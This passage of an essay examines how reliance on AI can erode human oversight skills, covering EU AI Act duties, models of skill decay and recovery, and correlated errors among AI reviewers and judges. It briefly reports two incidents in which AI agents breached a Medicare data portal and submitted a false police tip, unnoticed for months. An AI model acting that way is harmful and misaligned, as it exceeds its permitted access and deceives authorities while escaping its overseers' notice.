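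The radiology department could breach Article 26 if its catch rate fell far enough. But this duty doesn't set a minimum level of competence or require anyone to measure it. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that organisations often point to an organisation chart and assume this is enough. The department's chart wouldn't change if its catch rate fell from 90 to 78.

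Neither duty applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed both. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as ranking job applicants, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private clinic could therefore use the same software for years without ever coming under Article 26.

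The delay probably weakens incident reporting too. Article 73 starts on 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to technical standards and national authorities not being ready, which made compliance harder than expected. That is a fair argument for delaying rules on software design, but a weaker one for delaying Article 26, because a hospital doesn't need a European standard to count how many bleeds its radiologists catch.

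The same amendment softened a duty that already applied. Organisations used to have to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy". Now they must take measures to support its development, but needn't guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The lawmakers thought strict obligations would burden small firms and wouldn't suit every organisation. They may be right, but because the duty no longer sets a required level, an organisation can keep meeting it while its staff's AI literacy declines.

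### Why events attract attention

People judge how common a danger is partly by how easily they can think of examples. In a 1978 study by Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues, people thought tornadoes killed more Americans than asthma, though asthma killed about 20 times as many. Tornadoes are memorable, and most asthma deaths never reach the news.

News coverage strengthens the effect. Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg (2007) studied which disasters abroad appeared on American television news. For every person who died in a volcanic eruption, almost 40,000 had to die in a food shortage for the same chance of coverage. They also found that disasters were less likely to receive US aid when they coincided with other newsworthy events, such as the Olympics. A reviewer's declining skill is even harder to cover than a food shortage, because there are no victims to film until something goes wrong,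 and the story is then about the accident rather than the decline.

A slow loss also has no single date. If the radiologists catch two fewer bleeds per 100 each year, the number they catch takes six years to fall from 90 to 78, and no single year's change is large enough to stand out. By then the department may regard a lower figure as normal.

Finding someone responsible is equally hard. One manager cancelled the practice sessions, another raised the daily quota, and several good radiologists retired, all for sensible reasons. A patient whose bleed was missed can complain about that scan, but can't know that the same radiologist would have caught a similar one six years earlier.

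Regulators can assign a date to a slow loss by setting a threshold. American pilots who want to carry passengers must have made three take-offs and three landings in the previous 90 days. Nobody knows on which day a given pilot's skill becomes inadequate, and the day surely varies between pilots, but the rule makes the lapse easy to see and act on.

Politicians gain little from preventing a disaster that voters never see. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending with county results in US presidential elections. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but not for preparedness spending, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparedness saved about $15 in future damage. This doesn't prove that voters would object to preparedness, since many may not know about it. A hospital director who pays for radiologists to practise without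 AI faces a similar problem, because the expense appears in this year's budget but nobody can identify the patients whose deaths it prevented.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Researchers who study the worst risks from AI have also often focused on single events. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential). A decisive risk is a sudden, overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk builds up from smaller harms, such as manipulation, insecure systems and economic disruption, that don't look existential on their own but together pass a critical threshold.

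Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord as an example of the conventional view that a catastrophe has to be "a single decisive event", which excludes a series of smaller harms that add up to something terrible. California's law similarly limits its definition of catastrophic risk to deaths or damage arising "from a single incident". The definition could therefore cover an AI system that contributed to 60 deaths in one cyberattack, but not one that contributed to 60,000 deaths through separate mistakes that tired reviewers approved.

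An accumulative catastrophe may still end abruptly. In Kasirzadeh's account, smaller harms wear down society's resilience until some trigger causes a collapse. An incident report written afterwards would describe the trigger, which a more resilient society might have survived. But gradual disempowerment can happen without a final collapse.

The distinction helps classify risks, but it doesn't show how likely either kind is or when ordinary harms become an existential threat. Societies have absorbed much fraud, misinformation and job loss without collapsing, and someone who predicts that AI will be different needs evidence of where the threshold lies.

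### Testing the model behind "policy myopia"

In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, Subramanyam Sahoo tries to identify when a slow loss becomes irreversible. Policy myopia is the tendency to deal with visible crises before less visible structural problems. Sahoo argues that it makes institutions lose control in three stages. First, AI systems that select which information gets attention push dramatic issues to the top. Each crisis then takes money and analysts away from prevention, until the institution no longer has people who could plan it. Finally, the values built into AI systems become fixed because nobody has the capacity to contest them.

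The second stage is easy to recognise. An agency that moves its forecasters to emergency work every year will eventually lose its forecasters. Sahoo turns this into an equation for an institution's capacity to challenge AI decisions:

C′ = C × (1 − 0.08D − 0.09U)

C is this year's capacity and C′ is next year's. D is the share of decisions left to AI, from 0 to 1, and U is 1 if the capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. An institution that delegates everything and never practises loses 17% of its capacity a year. It has 39% left after five years, 16% after ten and 6% after fifteen. The loss becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years in the paper's main scenario, and after 8 to 50 years with other rates.

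Nothing in this equation can make C rise, so capacity never recovers, and if delegation continues it eventually falls below any threshold, whatever the rates. The form of the equation therefore guarantees a point of no return at all three of Sahoo's sets of rates, though Sahoo presents this as a sign that the result is robust. One of the paper's charts shows capacity recovering under its strongest reforms, which the printed equation cannot produce. Real institutions sometimes recover as well. The Finnish accountants were clearly relearning their work within about two years of losing their software.

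The rates of 8% and 9% are just as doubtful. For the effect of disuse, Sahoo cites studies that supposedly found skill losses of 5–20% a month, then converts them to 8–12% a year. Monthly losses of that size would compound to between 46% and 93% over a year. If the monthly figures are right, an institution would have years less than the model predicts.

Several of the works the paper cites also seem unsuited to the purpose. One source for the monthly losses is *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, which concerns words held briefly in mind rather than professional skills. According to its title, time alone does not cause the forgetting it studies. The paper cites *Feeding the beast: Superintelligence, corporate capitalism and the end of humanity* for the capability an organisation loses when important staff leave. The rates are best read as illustrations, not as a basis for working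 out how many years an actual regulator has left.

Sahoo's historical test uses US federal spending. Sahoo reports that spending on prevention, adjusted for inflation, fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and never returned to its earlier level after the financial crisis, and that its share of all federal spending fell from 86% to 52%. Those percentages can't be right, because the government spent well over $2 trillion in 2007. They make sense only as shares of prevention and emergency spending combined. Even with that correction, a smaller budget doesn't show that officials became less able to judge, and AI played little role in most of those years.

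Sahoo's main remedy, which doesn't depend on these numbers, is to protect prevention budgets so that a crisis can't consume them, and to accept that some of the money would look wasted. A hospital could do this on a small scale by reserving staff time for practice and testing, even in busy months.

### What incidents can reveal

Lawmakers have good reasons to put sudden failures first and to want a short list of serious cases. If an AI agent is inside a hospital's computers, somebody has to stop it immediately, while a department whose skills are slipping can usually wait until next month. A sudden failure is also easier to verify than a slow decline. If 1,000 hospitals each tested their radiologists once a year and reported any statistically significant fall, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, regulators would receive about 50 reports a year even if nobody's skill had changed.

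Investigating an accident can also expose a decline that routine supervision had missed. The two 737 MAX crashes led to inquiries that uncovered years of weak oversight by the FAA. Minor incidents help reveal declines too. In January 2013 the FAA told airlines that its analysis of normal flights, incidents and accidents showed an increase in manual flying errors, and it encouraged them to let pilots practise flying by hand. Nobody would have found this trend by looking at one crash, and because the analysis included normal flights, the FAA didn't have to wait for crashes.

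Two incidents from 2026 provide evidence of this kind because they took so long to come to light. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

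In July Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam, so it may have done no harm. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police objected that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it.

Neither incident killed or injured anyone, so neither would obviously count under California's definition. Yet the delays suggest that a company's agents can act on real government systems for weeks or months before the people affected hear about it. The delays don't show whether a company noticed late or noticed at once and then spent the time deciding what to disclose, and only noticing late is clearly a failure to detect. Two cases also don't show that detection has got worse, since nobody knows how quickly either company would have caught such an action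 a year earlier.

Incident reports could help officials estimate how long developers take to notice an incident. California and New York both require the date of the incident, but neither requires the date of discovery. The deadline for reporting runs from discovery, so a developer that takes a year to notice an incident and reports it the next day has complied. If developers meet their deadlines, an official can still estimate the delay before discovery by subtracting the incident date from the filing date. The estimate would be accurate to within 15 days in California and about three in New York.

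The states could publish the typical delay between an incident and its discovery each year without naming any company. The figures for recent years would be too low, because incidents that take two years to discover wouldn't be in the file yet. To see whether detection is slowing, officials would need a measure that treats each year the same, such as the number of incidents from each year that developers found within twelve months. That number could also fall because agents were behaving better, so officials would also need a test with a known number of errors.

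## Could AI do the checking instead?

If AI reviewers caught more errors than people did on such a test, it might not matter that people were getting worse. Many adults have forgotten how to do long division, which does little harm because calculators do it better. A commenter on the blog post *Cognitive outsourcing and human skill atrophy* goes further, arguing that if AI becomes truly general, it will have the skills to avert a crisis whether or not people still do.

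### How well AI already checks

AI has become good at reviewing code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He et al., 2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 past bugs from 98 open-source projects, without telling them there was a bug to find. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs at the time. The best AI model, Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9% of all the bugs, including 64.2% of those the human reviewers had missed. An earlier Claude model, tested the same way, caught 47.7%.

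The 50% figure for people reflects how the researchers chose the bugs, so comparing it with AI's 72% doesn't show that AI is better at finding them. The AI reviewers also did up to 25.5% worse on one company's private code, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the wider project.

AI also does well at reading mammograms. In a Swedish trial of almost 106,000 women, software decided whether one radiologist or two should read each mammogram, and marked suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports that screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% when two radiologists read every mammogram without it. The rate of false alarms was the same. But radiologists still read every mammogram, so the trial doesn't show that they could stop.

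*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's software on its own, using old mammograms from 115,973 British women. The software flagged 54.1% of the cancers that doctors diagnosed within the next 39 months, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. It also raised slightly more false alarms. Several of the researchers work for Google.

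### Proofs that a small program can check

Mathematics is the most favourable case for automated checking. In the programming language Lean, a person or an AI writes a proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from fixed rules. The kernel doesn't need to understand the proof or be as clever as its author. Lean's chief architect points out that others can also check the proof with a separate program (de Moura, 2026, *Lean*).

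In August 2026 Claude used Lean to write a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. The proof is 13 million lines long, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 450 days. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who leads a separate project to put the theorem into Lean, compiled the code and ran the standard checks himself instead of reading it all. Little depends on people being able to check such a proof line by line, so losing that skill would be about as harmless as losing the ability to do long division.

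The kernel can have bugs too. In 2026 the kernel and a separately written checker both accepted a false proof because of unrelated bugs, according to the Lean developers' *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*. But programmers can find and fix a bug in a small program far more easily than a blind spot in an AI model.

Anthropic says that people wrote no mathematics for the Fermat proof and only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem. That line matters because Lean's kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a statement but not that the statement is the one people meant.

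*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set reaches a maximum (roughly, an unbroken curve over a closed stretch has a highest point). It gives three plausible versions in Lean. One is correct. Another omits the condition that the set contains at least one point, which makes the statement false. The last requires only that for every point there is some point at least as high, which is trivially true because every point is as high as itself. The kernel would accept a proof of it, even though that proof would not show that a maximum exists.

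AI can help translate ordinary language into Lean, but it may change the meaning. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs. The system was less reliable when the student had made a mistake. Experts found that it had changed the meaning of 22 of 117 incorrect steps (19%), compared with 18 of 1,038 correct ones (2%). Lean rejects some kinds of mistake, so the system sometimes corrected the student's error to produce valid code.

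The formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, and thousands of people could confirm that it is right. It would be much harder to confirm that a formal description of a safe power grid leaves nothing out, and nobody has a formal definition of a fair hiring decision. Most work that people oversee has no equivalent of the kernel, so automated checking usually means that one AI model judges another's work.

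### What AI reviewers miss

AI reviewers handle some kinds of error better than others. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) reports that AI reviewers accepted about 1% of benchmark programs with a planted bug, but also rejected 14–16% of good programs. If 10 of every 100 programs had bugs, the reviewers would reject nearly all 10, along with 13 or 14 good ones.

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested AI reviewers on errors that AI agents had made themselves. The agents' code passed a benchmark's usual tests but failed stricter ones. Three recent Claude models reviewed it at three levels of effort, and every combination of model and effort level accepted at least 45% of the 55 wrong pieces of code. This figure may overstate the reviewers' mistakes, because in 32 cases the stricter test may have required more than the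 original request. Still, a reviewer that catches nearly every planted bug may miss many of the errors that AI makes in practice, so a company should test its reviewers on both.

AI reviewers seem weakest at judging whether instructions are right. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examines files in which developers tell coding agents how to behave. Human reviewers had raised 1,912 concerns about changes to these files, and the best of three AI reviewers raised only 3.9% of them. People commented much more often than AI on what was missing, while AI commented more on formatting. This suggests that AI can't yet replace human reviewers in this task, but it doesn't show that people are better reviewers overall, because the 3.9% figure leaves out any valid concerns that AI raised and people overlooked.

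### Two reviewers with the same blind spots

A company that doesn't trust one AI reviewer can add a second. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 errors and each reviewer misses 10% of them. If the reviewers' misses are independent, the second catches 90 of the 100 errors that got past the first, and 10 remain. If both miss the same errors, the second reviewer adds nothing and all 100 remain.

Most real cases lie in between. If m is the share of errors that each reviewer misses and r is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is m² + r × m × (1 − m). The table uses this formula for the AI reviewers and also shows the result if the second reviewer is a person whose misses are independent of the AI's.

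| Second reviewer | Correlation with the first | Errors that both miss, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| AI that misses 10% | 0 | 10 |
| AI that misses 10% | 0.2 | 28 |
| AI that misses 10% | 0.4 | 46 |
| AI that misses 10% | 1 | 100 |
| Person who misses 30% | 0 | 30 |
| Person who misses 60% | 0 | 60 |

A person who misses three times as many errors as the AI can therefore be a better second reviewer than another AI. This advantage disappears if the person's skills decline too far. With a correlation of 0.4 between the AI reviewers, the person has to catch at least 54% of errors to be the better choice.

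People and AI probably miss some of the same errors, because some errors are hard for anyone to see. But Kelly and colleagues found that the overlap is incomplete. In their simulation, a human reader and AI software together found 231 cancers that two human readers had missed, but missed 40 that the two readers had found.

### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. Accurate models often agree simply because both are right, so the measure, called CAPA, adjusts for the agreement that would occur by chance:

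CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A CAPA score of 0 means two models agree no more often than independent models of the same accuracy would, and a score of 1 means they always agree. Suppose two models answer 100 questions with four options each. Both are right on 85, each is wrong alone on 5, and they give the same wrong answer to the remaining 5. They agree on 90 questions, whereas independent models would agree on about 81.3. CAPA is therefore (90 − 81.3) / (100 − 81.3), or about 0.46. The full version uses the probability each model assigns to every option, not just its final answer.

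Goel and colleagues then had nine models mark the answers of 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Similar models were often more accurate, which explained part of this, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after adjusting for accuracy. For example, one judge marked 71% of the answers from a smaller model in its own family as correct and 67% of those from a rival, although the smaller model scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the rival scored 51%.

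Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in over 350 models. In one of its datasets, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

Some of these shared mistakes may come from errors in the tests. If an answer key is wrong, two good models will both give the right answer and both be marked wrong. Goel and colleagues also didn't establish that similarity causes the judges' bias, and they measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions.

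Later studies found that adding more judges helps little. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Human judges were worth 5.8 independent votes by the same measure, but Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, which may favour the human judges.

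Even AI judges that work differently can make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared ordinary language models with Jev, a model that gives a probability for each verdict without writing its reasoning. On the errors Jev was most confident about, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, versus the 50% expected if their errors were independent.

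Models' errors can be highly correlated without a shared flaw. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies. But an unlikely event will make all good forecasters wrong in the same direction, even if they reason differently. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more broadly that whether models agree too much depends on the baseline, models and questions that researchers choose.

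The evidence is still strong enough that two AI reviewers shouldn't be assumed independent just because different companies made them. A different kind of check is likely to help more than another AI opinion. For instance, *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes that when AI judges tend to miss the same factual errors, the riskiest claims they accept should go to a system that compares those claims with evidence. Running a program or taking a biopsy has the same advantage, since the result doesn't depend on an AI model's judgment.

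### What people would still have to do

The World Economic Forum piece on oversight uses the test of whether the people in charge could still do the job without the AI. That test is too strict for some tasks, as the Fermat proof shows. But even if machines did most of the checking, we would still need to measure four human capacities.

People would have to set the aims, which includes confirming that a formal statement or set of instructions means what they intended. An AI can draft the instructions and point out ambiguities, but it can't decide what people want. An organisation could measure how well its staff can confirm meaning by giving them several versions of an instruction and counting how often they notice that one has the wrong meaning.

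They would also have to choose the AI reviewers and audit them. When Kelly and colleagues ran Google's software alongside normal screening at 12 sites, it flagged 11–12% of women, compared with 4–5% for the first human readers. The researchers had set its threshold using mammograms from 2016, and conditions had changed by 2023. They noticed the problem within about two weeks and adjusted the threshold. Too many alarms are easy to spot, especially when people are reading the same images, but if the software had flagged too few women, the missed cancers might have taken years to appear. Auditors therefore need cases whose true outcome they know from a source other than AI.

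Someone has to judge disputed cases. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), 22 specialists settled cases in which the software and a human reader disagreed, and at one centre all cases that either had flagged. Their decisions spared about 3,900 women without cancer from being called back. They also overruled the software on 93 women who did have cancer, although in at least 36 of these cases it had marked the wrong place. Measuring how well people judge disputes means counting both the false alarms and the real problems they dismiss. It also means giving them a random sample of cases on which AI reviewers agree, because an error that every reviewer misses never becomes a dispute.

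Finally, people must be able to stop a system and carry on without it. The commenter's truly general AI wouldn't remove this need, since it might be the system that has to be stopped. In Kelly and colleagues' simulation, replacing the second human reader with software reduced initial human readings from 249,916 to 133,943. If a screening service cut its staff to match and then had to switch the software off, the remaining readers would have 87% more mammograms to read. The service could find out how well it would cope by working without the software one day a month and recording how far behind it fell.

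## When does a loss become locked in?

A loss of oversight capacity is locked in when rebuilding that capacity would take longer than the people affected can wait, or cost more than they can bear. If the screening service couldn't cope without its software, it could train more readers, but that would help only if its patients could wait.

The same loss can be locked in for one group and reversible for another. In *Charting a New Course*, an article for the US Navy, Arneson (2015) imagines a ship whose navigation systems all fail thousands of nautical miles from land. If nobody aboard can find the ship's position from the stars, the crew has no time to train someone, but the Navy as a whole does, as long as GPS works on its other ships.

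Discovering a loss early gives people more time to reverse it. Suppose a hospital needs nine months to retrain its staff in a skill and could manage without it for three. If it discovers the loss on the day it needs the skill, it is six months short. If a test reveals the loss a year earlier, the hospital has fifteen months and can finish retraining with six to spare.

### What lengthens rebuilding and shortens the wait

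Rebuilding takes longer when much of the knowledge is tacit, meaning that nobody has put it into words or symbols. According to a definition quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, some of it perhaps can't be put into words at all. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that designing nuclear weapons depends on such knowledge. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, the weapons would in an important sense be uninvented, and anyone who wanted them again would partly have to reinvent them.

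A shortage of teachers also slows rebuilding. So does long training, because doubling the number of trainees doesn't shorten a five-year apprenticeship. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) models a worker whose skill grows with practice and fades with AI use. When the skill takes long to build, the benefits of practice come slowly, so heavy reliance on AI makes more sense for whoever decides how much AI to use. An employer may therefore have the least reason to protect the skills that are hardest to replace.

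How long an organisation can manage with its AI switched off depends on how soon harm follows and whether somebody else can do the work. An accounting firm may have months before a tax deadline, while the operators of a power grid may have minutes. The time also shrinks as the organisation does more with AI. If software handles ten times as many cases as the staff ever did, a backlog builds up within days of switching it off.

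When a whole profession loses a skill, the skill takes longer to replace and institutions can't manage without it for as long. A hospital that has lost its skilled radiologists can send scans to its neighbours for a year while it recruits replacements. If every hospital in the country has lost them, there is nowhere to send the scans and nobody to recruit, and training new specialists takes years.

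### The enrichment paradox

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, offer the most explicit model of how losing skills to AI could become irreversible. The title borrows from ecology, where Michael Rosenzweig showed in 1971 that enriching the food supply of prey can destabilise both prey and predators. In the model, better AI can make human capability collapse. The first equation describes how capability changes:

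dH/dt = a(H + s)(1 − H)(1 − D) − bHD

H is human capability, from 0 to 1, and D is the share of work that people delegate to AI. The first term is learning, at rate a. People learn only from the work they still do, 1 − D, and learn faster if they already know something. Because of the small constant s, set at 0.01, they can relearn slowly from nothing, for example through schools and records. The second term is forgetting, at rate b.

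The second equation describes how delegation changes. For an average person it is:

dD/dt = D(1 − D)[g(K − H) + mD]

K is AI capability on the same scale as H, g is how strongly people respond to the gap between the two, and m is social pressure to conform. Delegation grows while AI outperforms people, and social pressure can keep it growing for a while even when AI doesn't.

When K is below 1, the equations have two stable outcomes. People either keep all their capability and delegate nothing, or delegate everything and have no capability left. Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 time steps. Average capability stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 at a K of 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. The steepest drop came near 0.85, which Park and colleagues call a critical threshold.

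It also reports that making people do 20% of their tasks without AI preserves most of their capability, and that a society that delegated to AI for a decade would need centuries to recover.

### Testing the threshold and the 20% rule

The evidence for the threshold is weak. For each of four fields, Park and colleagues calculated the forgetting rate from a single before-and-after figure or something similar, such as the 21% relative drop in the Polish colonoscopy study. As they acknowledge, a rate chosen to match one number will always match it. Some of the numbers are doubtful too. They treat the 38% of pilots who failed a test as a 38% loss of capability, and convert a correlation between GPS use and spatial memory into a 30% decline.

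A larger test used school mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, with internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. The model fitted 102 scores well with only three parameters. But falling scores have many possible causes, and no country gave up the internet, so the data can't show whether scores would recover if one did. Park and colleagues say the evidence supports their decay rates but not yet the threshold or the two stable outcomes.

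AI has already passed the threshold, according to the paper's table comparing models with human experts on tests of general knowledge, programming, medicine and law. GPT-4 averaged 0.86 in March 2023, or 0.83 with a lower estimate of its bar exam result, and later models reached 0.94 in 2024 and 0.96 in 2025. If the simulation is right, human capability in the affected work is heading for about a twentieth of its maximum. But the paper doesn't specify how long a simulated time step lasts, so we can't tell whether the collapse is overdue. It also calls the scores upper bounds, since exams may overstate how well AI does real work.

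The threshold also depends on where people start. In the main simulations g and m are both 0.5, so delegation grows whenever K + D is greater than H. The simulated people begin with an H of about 0.8 and a D of about 0.1. At a K of 0.9, K + D is about 1.0, so they delegate more and more. With the same AI, people who started with an H of 0.95 and a D of 0.02 would delegate less over time and keep their skills.

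The claim about 20% practice doesn't match the paper's results. At a K of 0.9, capability ends at 0.305 with the 20% practice rule and 0.159 without it. That is 92% higher, but people began at about 0.8, so they still lose more than 60% of their capability. They stay above 0.5 only if they do 40% of tasks without AI.

Even these figures assume that AI can do only 70% of the work, a limit that appears in neither printed equation. Without that limit, the first equation gives a much bleaker answer. Suppose people always do 20% of tasks themselves and delegate the other 80%. With the paper's baseline rates (a = 0.05, b = 0.03), capability stops changing when

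0.05 × (H + 0.01) × (1 − H) × 0.2 = 0.03 × H × 0.8

which gives an H of about 0.007. To hold capability at 0.5, people would have to do 54% of the work. But if they forgot at a fifteenth of the assumed rate, 20% practice would keep capability at 0.84. An employer can't take a safe amount of practice from this model without first measuring how fast its own staff forget and relearn.

### How long recovery takes in the model

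Park and colleagues estimate that recovering from zero takes about 1/(as), which is 100/a, or 2,000 time units at their baseline learning rate. This assumes that people keep learning as slowly as they do at the beginning, but in the equation, learning speeds up as capability grows.

If people delegate nothing, D is 0 and the first equation becomes dH/dt = a(H + s)(1 − H). Integrating it from a capability of 0 up to H gives the time required:

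t = ln[(H + s) / (s(1 − H))] / (a(1 + s))

When H is 0.5 and s is 0.01, the fraction inside the logarithm is 0.51/0.005, or 102. Its natural logarithm is 4.62, and dividing that by 1.01 gives 4.6. Recovery to 0.5 therefore takes about 4.6/a, which at the baseline rate is 92 time units, less than a twentieth of the 2,000 given in the paper's supplement. Elsewhere the paper reports 77.8 units for the same s, which is almost exactly what the formula gives if people start at 0.01 instead of 0.

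The claim about centuries also fails. If a time unit is a year, ten years of complete delegation at the baseline rates would lower capability from 0.8 to 0.59. People would then need about 20 years without AI to get back to 0.8, which is slow but within a single career.

The rates fitted to school scores imply a longer recovery. In that fit, a is only 0.013, so if that is a yearly rate, capability would take about 350 years to rise from zero to 0.5. But the forgetting rate from the same fit is so low that a decade of complete delegation would remove only 4% of capability, and it would take centuries to fall close to zero.

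The climb from 0 to 0.1 takes more than half of the 92 units. Getting from 0.1 to 0.5 takes only 42, because people then have something to build on. An organisation that keeps a few competent people, or good records and a working training programme, could therefore recover much faster than one that starts from nothing. In the model, raising s from 0.01 to 0.1 halves the time needed to get from 0 to 0.5.

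### The incentive to keep delegating

These recovery times assume that people stop using AI, but under the second equation they have no reason to. Suppose a government withdraws AI for 92 units, until capability is back at 0.5, and then allows it again with a K of 0.9. AI still outperforms people, so they start delegating again and their capability falls back towards zero. The ban would have to last about 135 units, until capability reached 0.9, before people had a reason to keep doing the work themselves. If AI is as good as the best people, no ban would be long enough. In this model, the loss is therefore locked in mainly by the incentive to keep delegating, since people can relearn within a reasonable time if something stops them from delegating again.

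Lock-in arises under the same condition in another model, from Huang and Vishnoi's (2026) *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*. If a learner always delegates a fixed share of tasks, skill settles at the same level wherever it started. With the default settings, someone who delegates half of all tasks ends up with a third of full skill. Two outcomes are possible only when learners delegate more because AI seems to be doing better than they are. Small differences in initial skill or reliance can then decide whether someone ends up highly skilled or dependent, and more capable AI makes dependence more likely.

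In Caosun and Aral's model, nothing prevents workers from relearning lost skills. If expertise takes roughly a decade to build, a worker who has lost all skill and stops using AI regains half of it in about seven years. The loss lasts only because whoever sets the level of AI use keeps it high. In one example, a manager who expects to stay three years sets AI use at 26%, while a worker planning a ten-year career would choose 14%. The worker's skill settles at 75% of its potential under the manager's choice and 86% under the worker's own.

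The agreement between these models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all assume that practice restores skill and leave out the possibility that nobody is left who can teach it.

The incentive to let workers' skills decline may get stronger as AI becomes more reliable. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm that needs its workers mainly when AI fails. When failures are rarer, the firm has less reason to maintain the workers' skills, and the workers have fewer chances to use them. A system that fails often is barely worth using, so firms may invest most in skills when AI is moderately reliable.

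Competition for staff can push the other way. If firms can't easily outbid each other on pay, they may attract workers by offering jobs that build valuable skills. But in the model, this mainly benefits workers whose skills are already close to AI's, so a firm might neglect its weakest workers even though it would depend on them if the AI failed.

### Skills that came back

Nobody has shown that AI use destroys an ability permanently. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) built a model in which AI can eliminate the state where people keep both their reasoning and their knowledge. But they call irreversible decline "a modeling hypothesis and an open empirical question".

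People usually relearn a forgotten skill faster than they first learned it, an effect psychologists call savings. *Interference Underlies Attenuation upon Relearning in Sensorimotor Adaptation* describes savings as almost universal. The one exception it gives is the body's unconscious adjustment to a disturbance, such as a cursor that moves at an angle to the hand, which can be weaker the second time. *Effects of the amount of practice and time interval between practice sessions* found larger savings in people who had practised for longer. These are laboratory studies of simple movements, so they offer limited guidance on how quickly someone could relearn to judge an AI system's work.

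Schildt, Pohjola and colleagues (2026) studied a skill closer to professional work. In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, they retested 25 medical students a year after an eight-hour course in stitching under magnification. The students' time for 12 stitches had risen from 28.5 to 34.1 minutes and their errors from 42 to 56. After one more attempt, they were as fast as they had been straight after the course. The quality of their work also improved but remained significantly lower than it had been then.

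The students had warmed up before the earlier tests but not before this one, so part of the decline may not have been forgetting. They were also beginners doing a simple task. Still, their speed came back before their quality did, so a hospital that judged returning staff by their speed would think they had recovered sooner than they had.

The enrichment model doesn't distinguish between a radiologist who has forgotten how to read scans unaided and one who never learned, although the first would probably learn faster, an effect called savings. Rebuilding the skill could therefore take longer every year as people who learned with AI replace retirees who learned before it, even if tests of unassisted performance show no change.

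Institutions can also revive skills they have dropped. The US Navy used to teach officers to navigate by measuring the angles of stars, then dropped the subject because computers were easier. Arneson reports that the Navy's university training programme stopped teaching it in 2000 and the Naval Academy in 2006. According to KSL's *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation*, the 2010 curriculum manual didn't mention it.

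The Navy resumed celestial navigation training for ships' navigators in 2011, as TheBlaze's *There was a stir when the Naval Academy stopped teaching this old-school* (2015) reports, and at the Naval Academy in 2015, partly because officers worried that GPS had no backup. Michigan Public (2016) describes an instructor asking a class of 20 who had ever found their position by the stars. One student half-heartedly raised her hand and another wavered.

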